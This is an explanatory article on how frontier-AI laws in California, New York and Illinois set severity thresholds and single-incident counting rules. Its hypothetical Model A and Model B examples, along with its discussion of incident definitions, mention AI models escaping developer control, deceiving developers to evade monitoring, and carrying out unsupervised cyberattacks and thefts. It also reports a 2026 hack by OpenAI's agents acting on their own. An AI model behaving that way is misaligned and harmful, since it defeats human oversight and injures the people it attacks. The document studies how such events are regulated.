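# Single-incident severity thresholds in frontier AI laws and safety frameworks

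## What a severity threshold decides

A severity threshold is the amount of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, at which a legal duty or a company's own safety commitment starts to apply. Since 2025, lawmakers have put such thresholds into laws on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models trained with the most computing power (more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, in the US state laws). California did so first, in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025.

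New York and Illinois have since adopted a definition of catastrophe that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls "virtually identical" to California's. The European Union's AI Act regulates the same class of models through a different concept, "systemic risk". The rules apply to few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Several of these also publish their own severity thresholds.

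No federal statute displaces the state definitions. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement among the attempts to override state AI laws, but no act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws cover.

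### Why these laws define catastrophe

A general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and answer chemistry questions, so what can go wrong ranges from a bad recipe to help with a weapon. If a law only told developers to "assess the risks", they would have to assess everything, and no regulator could tell when they had finished. SB 53 narrows the task in two ways. First, it classifies companies by size. A "frontier developer" has trained a frontier model or begun to, and a "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Second, it limits the harms by severity, using the defined term "catastrophic risk".

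The definition of catastrophic risk matters because the law's main duties refer to it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes a frontier AI framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The framework therefore doesn't have to cover harms outside the definition.

- Publishing a safety framework. A large frontier developer must write a framework, post it online, follow it and review it at least once a year. Among other things it must explain how the company decides that a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These capability thresholds (can the model help build a pathogen?) depend on the severity threshold, since a developer first has to know which outcomes it is trying to prevent.
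- Assessing models. When it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. It must also send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
- Reporting incidents. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
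- Protecting whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents and who discloses, with reasonable cause, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

The New York and Illinois laws impose much the same duties to publish, assess and report, with a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which no other state had done, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

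Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. SB 53 does not make a developer pay for the catastrophe itself. Other laws still apply to harms below the threshold, because SB 53 adds to existing duties rather than replacing them.

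A dispute from September 2026 illustrates why the term's definition matters. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. The allegation has legal weight only because California's definition covers models that evade their developer's control. It would be hard to apply the act to a missing study of whether the same model makes its users lonelier.

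### The four parts of a definition

In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three listed kinds of thing. Any definition of this type has four parts, and a drafter can change each independently.

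A severity threshold sets the amount of harm required, which is the part people quote, and the rules for counting that harm. The state test counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an explosion that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 meets it with a total of 51. Injuries and property damage are tested separately and cannot be combined, so an explosion that injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property does not meet it. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in a company's share price does not count.

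The counting rule determines which harms a person may add together before comparing the total with the threshold amount. Suppose 200 people die on a city's roads in a year and the worst crash kills five. Counting by year gives a total of 200, while counting by crash gives at most five, even if the statute's number is the same. A counting rule that adds up only the harm from one incident is a single-incident clause, and each of the three state laws has one.

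Under the state laws, a risk is a catastrophic risk only if it involves the model doing something on a list: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. If hospital staff relied on a frontier model to calculate doses and one arithmetic error poisoned 60 patients in one night, the harm would be large enough and would come from a single event. The risk of such an error would still not be a catastrophic risk, because a calculation error under staff supervision is not on the list.

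The causal link sets how much the model must have contributed to the harm. A chatbot contributes to a poisoning if it explains why the poisoner's last batch failed and how to fix the next one, but hardly at all if it corrects the spelling in the poisoner's letter to a chemical supplier. SB 53 does not define "materially", though it excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. Drafters can require a closer link. The version of New York's bill awaiting the governor's signature in late 2025 required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

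### Model A and Model B

Comparing two imaginary models isolates the counting rule. Model A, acting unsupervised, carries out one cyberattack on a power company that wrecks $1.5 billion worth of generators and control systems. Model B runs as an automated agent for thousands of unconnected users. Over a year, also unsupervised, it sends false invoices that trick 5 million people out of $300 each, for the same total of $1.5 billion. The thefts are not part of a common plan.

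| Part of the definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | $1.5 billion, over the $1 billion line | 5,000,000 × $300 = $1.5 billion, over the line |
| Listed conduct | Unsupervised cyberattack | Unsupervised theft by false pretense |
| Causal link | The model carries out the attack | The model carries out each theft |
| Counting rule | One incident, so $1.5 billion counts | Five million incidents, the largest worth $300 |
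| Within "catastrophic risk"? | Yes | No |

Both models in the example commit conduct on the list, so only the counting rule separates them. If Model B gave bad financial advice instead of stealing, its conduct would also fall outside the list, and it would be unclear which part of the definition excluded it. Model B steals from almost 13,700 people a day, but SB 53 does not require its developer to address the possibility of such thefts in its framework or to summarize any assessment of it at release. An employee who warned about the thefts could not rely on the act's protection for reports of catastrophic danger, though California's general whistleblower statute would still apply.

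The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer omits the clause and presents the amount of harm and the kinds of conduct as alternatives, any one of which is enough, so Model B would qualify under that summary. Brookings' account also omits it. The clause is in the enacted text, and it was in the definition in a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill, but the enacted text does not define "incident". It seems clear enough that 5 million thefts for unconnected users are not a single incident, but if one gang had directed Model B from one server, a lawyer could argue that the whole campaign was.

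### Risks and incidents

Severity thresholds appear in two kinds of definition and serve a different purpose in each. A risk definition describes what could happen, and developers use it before any harm occurs to decide what to test for and guard against. An incident definition describes what has happened, and developers use it to decide what to report, usually under a deadline and before all the facts are known.

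"Catastrophic risk" is a risk definition. "Critical safety incident" is an incident definition, and in the state laws it covers four things:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model and a death or bodily injury results;
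4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Items 1 and 3 require only one injured person. The single-incident clause applies to items 2 and 4, which use the term "catastrophic risk". Once Model A's attack has happened, its developer must report it under item 2. Model B's developer has nothing to report, because nobody has been hurt, no one has touched the weights, and no single theft comes close to the threshold amount. If Model B escaped its developer's control during one theft and a victim was injured as a result, the developer would have to report that theft but not the other 4,999,999.

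The EU's AI Act also uses separate terms, defining "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) and "serious incident" in Article 3(49). *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that every category of serious incident requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights, and that in California's list only the item on deception applies without confirmed harm.

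An incident definition can therefore miss an event that most people would call serious. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack OpenAI's agents carried out in the summer of 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI had by then asked the state to amend the law to cover more kinds of serious incident.

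### Harm without one event

Model B's thefts are an example of accumulating harm, which consists of many separate, individually small injuries or losses not caused by any single event. The total is unusually easy to calculate from a list of the thefts, because each has a victim, a date and a price.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. They describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the user finds it harder to consider any other explanation. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it commonly happens. If it does happen, no reviewer could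 find the harm by checking replies one at a time or calculate it by adding them up, because it depends partly on the order of the replies and the user's reactions. Li and colleagues also warn against treating accumulation and incidents as mutually exclusive, because a long pattern of use can contain recognizable incidents and contribute to a later catastrophe.

The same contrast appeared earlier in writing about human extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which AI destroys humanity's prospects through abrupt large-scale events, with an alternative in which the damage accumulates. The paper treats the philosopher Toby Ord as a representative of the decisive view, because he considers an existential catastrophe to be by its nature "a single decisive event". The harm in question is far greater than 51 injuries, but both cases raise the question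 of which harms may be added together.

A standing condition is an ongoing harm spread over a large population, with no clear start, end or triggering event. Gomez and colleagues introduced the term for AI incident reporting, and their examples are psychological harm from conversations with AI, cumulative manipulation and the slow erosion of reliable information. They cite Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude, which found severe "disempowerment potential" (roughly, a danger that the exchange leaves the user less able to judge or act independently) in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues class standing conditions as harms already under way, but the analysis measured how often conversations showed warning signs, not how many people were harmed or how badly.

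An aggregation clause adds up harms across several events, users or months. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already has one, which requires banks and other financial firms to count related computer failures together if they share a root cause. An earlier draft of SB 53 came close to one with the phrase "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* records.

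These wordings would treat Model B differently. Under a clause that added up all of a model's thefts over twelve months, Model B would pass $1 billion at theft number 3,333,334. The "scheme, or course of conduct" wording would probably cover the thefts if one gang were behind the invoices, but might well not if the users were unconnected. Both clauses are harder to apply to a standing condition, such as a gradual change in what millions of people believe, because it has no separate losses to add up.

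## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's single-incident clause comes from the second of two bills by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed, let the damage from several attacks count together. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, counts only the harm from a single incident.

### "Critical harm" in SB 1047

In its first form, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), SB 1047 depended on the term "hazardous capability". A model had one if somebody could use it to bring about any of these harms and would find that significantly harder without it:

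- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts autonomously in ways that would break California's Penal Code if a human did the same;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

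Only the cyberattack item had a rule for adding up damage from separate incidents. The $500 million could come from "a single incident or multiple related incidents", so ten linked attacks on ten water companies, causing $60 million in damage each, would have met the threshold. The item on autonomous crime had no such wording. When a legislature puts a limit in one item of a list and leaves it out of the next, courts often presume it did so on purpose. On that presumption, all the damage from a model's autonomous crimes would have counted together. Model B, the imaginary agent that sends false invoices for $300 each, would have passed $500 million after 1,666,667 thefts.

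The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, lists the cyberattack item as $500 million of damage but omits the bill's wording about incidents. Senators who relied on it would not have known that the bill had a rule for counting damage across incidents.

The June 5 amended text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) still had the phrase "multiple related incidents". It also tightened the item on autonomous crime to require that the model injure someone or steal or harm property. Between June and the final vote at the end of August, the drafters rewrote the definition around the term "critical harm". In the final text, the cyberattack item covers mass casualties as well as $500 million of damage when a model conducts "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on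 critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for doing so.

The word "related" no longer appeared. This makes no difference if one attacker strikes ten water companies. It might matter if ten unconnected gangs each used the same model against one company. Those attacks are hardly "related incidents", but a lawyer could call them a series that one model conducted.

The final item on autonomous crime still had no rule for counting incidents. It covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human supervision, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, described the whole money test as $500 million in damages "from related incidents", which is narrower than the text. Unrelated thefts by Model B would fail the test as thezvi described it, but the item on autonomous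 crime did not exclude them.

SB 53 dropped two other features of SB 1047's definition of "critical harm". SB 1047 put no number on "mass casualties", so a developer would have had to guess whether 30 deaths were enough. It would also have raised the $500 million threshold each year with inflation, starting in 2026.

SB 1047 would have attached stricter duties and heavier penalties to its definition than SB 53 does. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a way to shut the model down completely and a yearly outside audit. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. SB 53 is the lighter law but has the narrower counting rule, although one might expect a legislature to pair a narrow trigger with strict duties.

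### The veto and the working group

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted a long extract from his veto message in two staff analyses of SB 53, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for hearings on July 16 and September 11. In the extract, Newsom objects that the bill chose models by size and cost, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objects that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He does not mention there how the bill counted harm.

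Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53's drafters set out to follow it.

The passages on scope that committee staff quote from the report deal with which risks a law should address and which companies it should cover. For risks, the group recommended that policymakers look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that foundation models add to that of older technology such as search engines. For companies, it advised using computing power, if at all, as an easy-to-apply first filter. It cautioned against thresholds based on general facts about a company, because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, and gave the Chinese developer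 DeepSeek as an example. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace their metrics as well as update the numbers.

SB 53 followed this advice only in part. The final text includes a $500 million revenue test. In their letter on the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the working group's caution against such a test.

None of these recommendations settles how a law should add up harms. The marginal-risk test comes closest because it helps explain the list of conduct. Committee staff justified each item by arguing that it would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models. That argument is plausible for pathogens and large cyberattacks. It is less plausible for theft, and it gives no reason to count each theft separately. A model that can write five million persuasive false invoices, each tailored to its recipient, also adds a capability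 that a search engine could not.

The group's historical examples involve harm that builds up over time. According to the committee's analyses, the report cites the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, and energy companies' own simulations that had predicted future harms. The group used both cases to argue that companies should disclose their internal research on risk, and staff repeated the tobacco comparison when they explained SB 53's transparency reports. But because cigarettes kill smokers one at a time over decades, a tobacco disclosure law with a single-incident clause would not have required companies to disclose what they knew about lung cancer.

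Committee staff also had a category for harms of this sort. They grouped AI risks under the three headings of the International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 review by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio: malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic risks" that arise because many people and institutions depend on the same models. They put labor market disruption, privacy losses and the danger that one flawed model fails everywhere at once under the last heading. The enacted findings, as AGORA reproduces them, trace catastrophic risk only to malicious uses and malfunctions. Staff had noted that some harms, such as bias, privacy violations and lost jobs, were already happening, while loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors were less established. So SB 53 mainly addresses the harms with weaker evidence. Its supporters could answer that a disclosure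 law is a reasonable way to get that evidence.

### Two texts of SB 53

The definition changed a good deal in the two months before the legislature finished with it.

| Part of the definition | Text of July 8, 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
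| Counting rule | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "a single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |

The enacted text lowered the casualty threshold but narrowed the rule for which deaths count together. If an unsupervised agent disabled one hospital's systems and 60 patients died, the enacted text would cover it, but the July text would not have, because 60 is below its threshold. If a group instead set the agent loose on twelve hospitals over six months and ten patients died at each, the July text would very likely have counted the 120 deaths together as the result of one scheme. The enacted text would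 count each hospital's ten deaths separately, unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident.

The lower casualty figure therefore covers more single disasters, but the narrower counting rule excludes campaigns of smaller ones. Which change matters more depends on the form that AI harm takes, and there was little data on that in 2025. The monetary threshold stayed at $1 billion, twice SB 1047's, so nothing there offset the narrower counting rule.

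The list of conduct also narrowed, which can exclude a large single event that the counting rule would let in. If a criminal uses a model's help at every stage of a cyberattack and does $2 billion of damage in one night, the July text covers the case because the model assisted. SB 1047 would also cover it if the model's instructions were precise and the target was critical infrastructure. Because a human directed the attack, the enacted text covers it only if the model also escaped its user's control. Arson is a serious felony in California but isn't on the enacted list, so if unsupervised machines burned down $1 billion worth of empty warehouses, the risk would fall outside the definition unless the machines had also evaded control or the fires came from a cyberattack.

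### The unexplained change

In July, committee staff defended the definition, which still included "scheme, or course of conduct", saying it captured "only the most dire situations". At the committee's hearing that month, Wiener agreed to amendments that halved the casualty figure. The committee's summary of the amendments lists capability thresholds, a revenue test, outside audits and several other changes, but not the new figure, which appears only in the marked-up bill.

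The words "scheme, or course of conduct" had disappeared by September 5, when the bill was last amended. The committee's September analysis gives no specific reason for removing them. It lists ways the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns": it no longer required audits, the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million, the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors had lost whistleblower protection. The list also includes narrower and more refined definitions, such as the merging of the separate term "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk", but it does not mention the counting rule by name.

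The drafters may have given up the longer phrase because opponents asked them to, as with much else on the list. Or they may have lost the extra words when they merged the two definitions, since they had to rewrite the end of the sentence anyway. That part used to refer to conduct "involving a dangerous capability" and now describes a model doing one of the listed things. The general remark about opposition concerns supports the first explanation, but it is weak evidence about any particular phrase.

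The letters in the September analysis don't settle the question. Anthropic, which supported the bill, paraphrased catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to a "mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", which ties the deaths to an incident but not the money. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who opposed the bill unless it was amended, wrote about the revenue test, companies that modify other firms' models, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. They did not object to the counting rule, but they were writing about the September 5 text, which no longer contained the longer phrase, so they may have had little reason to. They did argue that "catastrophic risk" left too much to interpretation for a whistleblower rule and asked for a bright line, which a single-incident clause comes closer to than "course of conduct" does.

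### The enacted definition and its exclusions

The enacted definition has three express exclusions, and the act adds a rule about share prices.

The exclusion for public information applies when a person could find much the same information in a source "other than a foundation model". If a pathogen recipe is in a library, a model that repeats it creates no catastrophic risk under the act. If the only other source is another company's chatbot, the exclusion does not apply. Without this limit, once one model had revealed dangerous information, the developers of all later models could claim the exclusion for it.

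A second exclusion removes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so the act does not cover a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model and kills more than 50 people. Another excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. For example, if a hospital's dosing program uses a frontier model only to translate its menus into Spanish, and an error in the program's own arithmetic kills 60 patients, the act does not hold the model's developer responsible.

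The drafters needed to exclude falls in share prices because the act's definition of property includes intangible property, such as shares. Without the exclusion, almost any serious accident at a large listed company would pass the $1 billion threshold. If a cyberattack destroys $30 million of equipment and the company's market value then falls by $4 billion, only the $30 million counts. The exclusion covers only lost value, so if an unsupervised model stole $2 billion worth of shares, the theft would presumably still count.

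The change from "rights in money or property" to plain "property" leaves the harder question of whether lost income counts. A cyberattack might close a port for two weeks and cost shippers $1.2 billion in sales without destroying or stealing anything. Lost sales are not obviously damage to property, even intangible property. SB 1047 did not have this problem because its critical-harm items referred simply to "damage". This also matters for accumulating harm, because many of the losses that people attribute to AI, such as lost wages, are losses of income. A clause that added up a year's losses would still miss these if the word "property" stayed.

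### Whether the clause limits deaths

The enacted sentence lists deaths and serious injuries, then property damage, followed by "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". No comma precedes "arising", so the phrase might limit both kinds of harm or only the property damage, which comes immediately before it.

The last-antecedent rule gives the property-only reading some support. Under that rule, courts normally apply a qualifying phrase to the nearest thing it could describe, which here is the damage to property. If the property-only reading were right, the act would cover far more than is commonly thought. Deaths could be added up across any number of events, so a foreseeable risk that 51 people would die over five years after relying on a model's medical advice would be a catastrophic risk.

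The list of conduct is strong evidence against applying the incident requirement only to property losses. The list appears in the sentence only as a description of the incident, which must be one in which a model gives weapons help, commits an unsupervised crime or evades control. If the incident requirement doesn't apply to deaths, neither does the list, and any way in which a model could foreseeably contribute to 51 deaths would be enough, including ordinary mistakes. Yet the list begins with help in making weapons whose main purpose is to kill, and goes on to murder and assault. It's hard to believe that the drafters included murder only for cases where it also threatened $1 billion of property.

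If the list applies to deaths, the single-incident limit must too, because the words about conduct describe the incident.

Committee staff understood the sentence in the same way. In their September analysis, they listed deaths and property damage as two bullet points and then wrote that "such harm must arise from a single incident". The analysis is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the bullet on property damage still uses the phrase "rights in money or property", which the amendments had already replaced. But staff had removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the sentence about the incident, so they had at least considered that sentence.

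This evidence makes it very likely that the drafters meant the clause to apply to deaths, injuries and property damage alike, although a comma would have made that clear.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The list of critical safety incidents, which decides what a developer must report, narrowed during the summer of 2025 too.

| Kind of incident | Text of July 8, 2025 | Enacted text | Does anyone have to die or be hurt? |
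|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them | Reportable in every case | Reportable if death or bodily injury results | Yes, at least one person |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable, under the narrower definition of catastrophic risk | No, if property losses from the incident pass $1 billion; otherwise more than 50 people |
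| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes, at least one person |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it | Also has to show materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

The committee's July amendments would have added a fifth kind, requiring a developer to report the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own safety protocol, even if no harm occurred. The enacted list omits this. Committee staff described the September changes as limiting certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

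That limit works poorly for the theft of weights. A state-backed group might copy a model's weights in March and use the copy to injure people in November. Under the enacted text, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only when the injury happens, and the developer has 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. By then the state has lost eight months in which it could have warned possible targets. The developer may also never learn that its stolen model was used to cause the injury.

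The loss-of-control item has a similar gap for financial damage. If an agent escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the developer doesn't have to report it under that item. The loss is also too small to count as a catastrophic risk that materialized. Only the item on deception could apply, and only if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July wording would have covered the event, because it counted financial damage of any size. According to Pho's reporting, the hack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 fell outside SB 53. The July wording might also have covered that hack, if it cost its victim money and amounted to a loss of control.

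SB 1047 defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as any of four events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use of a model to cause critical harm. Only the last involved harm, so the regulator would have heard about near misses, while the incidents reported under SB 53 are mostly injuries. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had 72 hours to report.

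None of the four descriptions fits accumulating harm such as Model B's thefts. The act requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a reporting form that includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. This form doesn't suit a standing condition either, such as a slow loss of users' ability to make their own decisions, because such a condition has no incident date.

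Members of the public can use the same form, which follows the working group's recommendation to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. The group had in mind the systems governments use in other fields to collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. Those systems are useful largely because pooling many small reports reveals patterns that no single report would. California's office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Public reports are also supposed to concern critical safety incidents, so a complaint of minor harm would not qualify even if a thousand people made similar ones.

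### Changing the definition

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The act does not require it to review "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so its advice to the legislature may address which companies the law covers without addressing which harms it covers.

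This follows from the history of the provision. Earlier versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, and the September amendments replaced that power with advice from the department. Both versions concerned who had to comply. The working group's call for metrics that lawmakers can replace was also about which models and companies to cover, and the legislature applied it to that question. In the act's findings, the legislature anticipates that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may be necessary for them, but it makes no similar remark about other kinds of harm.

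Changing the counting rule would therefore take an ordinary bill, and no occasion for one is scheduled. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not adjust its threshold for inflation each year. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in 2035 would buy what about $744 million bought in 2025, so the threshold would fall by about a quarter in real terms, though it would still apply to one incident at a time.

From January 1, 2027, when the department's first review is also due, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Both will be anonymous and aggregated, and they will be the first official evidence of how the reporting rules work. Outsiders cannot request individual incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law, although the state may share them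 with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other agencies. The Midas Project's September 2026 accusation against OpenAI was about risk assessments that companies must publish, which anyone can look for on a developer's website. Outsiders have no comparable way to check whether a developer should have reported an incident. A low number in the first annual report could mean that few serious things went wrong, or that most of what went wrong did not fit the four descriptions.

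## New York and Illinois adopt the same formula

New York's legislature first wrote its own definition of catastrophic harm, which had no single-incident clause. In March 2026, before any developer had published a safety plan under that definition, the legislature replaced it with California's. Illinois enacted the same wording in July.

### "Critical harm" in the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. Lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it on California's model but had not yet done so, although press accounts that day described the rewrite as complete. Hochul reportedly signed the June text after lawmakers promised to amend it in the new year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency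 Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

The duties in the June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), depended on the term "critical harm", which meant "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or "at least one billion dollars of damages to rights in money or property". A large developer's model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through the model's own conduct with no meaningful human intervention. Such conduct counted only if a human who did the same would be committing a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence under the state's penal law, or soliciting or aiding one.

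This definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident or a related series, or to occur within a set period. Model B, with its false invoices for $300 each, would have caused a critical harm at its 3,333,334th theft, because theft is a crime of intent and stolen money is plainly damage to "rights in money".

Two other provisions might have narrowed that result. If an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the actor's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's "probable consequence" test applied only when a human actor intervened. The users who set Model B running might count as such actors. The reporting rule also referred to a "known incidence of critical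 harm" and required the developer to give its date, which suits a single event better than a running total. But the definition itself had no such limit, and a court would have had to borrow it from the reporting rule, so the thefts would probably have counted together.

The June text attached strict duties to this broad definition. A large developer had to put safeguards in place before releasing a model, and could not release it if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that foresaw millions of small thefts might have had to withhold Model B. Reporting would also have been awkward, because the 72-hour period would have begun when the developer learned enough to believe that the total had reached $1 billion, and the developer might never have heard from most of the victims.

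### What the March 2026 amendment changed

Lawmakers introduced the promised amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law. Unless something else delayed it, New York had a catastrophe law with no single-incident clause for about eight days.

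| Part of the definition | Signed December 2025 | Signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Money | At least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, not counting lost share value |
| Counting rule | None | "a single incident" |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
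| Crimes by an unsupervised model | Any penal-law crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or aiding one | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | Not listed | Listed |

The amended New York text, S. 8828, covers some harms that the original missed. If an unsupervised model tampers with a town's water supply and seriously injures 70 people, the harm meets the new casualty threshold but would not have met the old one. A model that escapes its developer's control and causes a disaster without committing a crime is also newly covered. Every frontier developer must now report incidents, whereas the original law required this only of developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training frontier models.

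If the same model injured ten people in each of ten towns over a year, the original law would have counted all 100 injuries together, but the amended text counts each town's ten separately unless the injuries arise from one incident. The amendment also removed arson and reckless endangerment from the list of crimes, and the law no longer covers help that an unsupervised model gives to a human criminal, except with weapons. The amendment dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models as well, so New York, like California, now mostly requires companies to publish and report.

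The amendment narrowed incident reporting in a similar way. The original law required a report when someone stole a model's weights, when a model acted on its own without a user's request, when technical controls failed critically, or when someone used a model without authorization. These events had to be reported even if nobody was hurt, as long as they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The amendment substitutes California's four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require actual harm. SB 53 missed the hack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. New York's original list arguably would have covered it, because the agents were acting on their own and nobody had asked them to attack that target.

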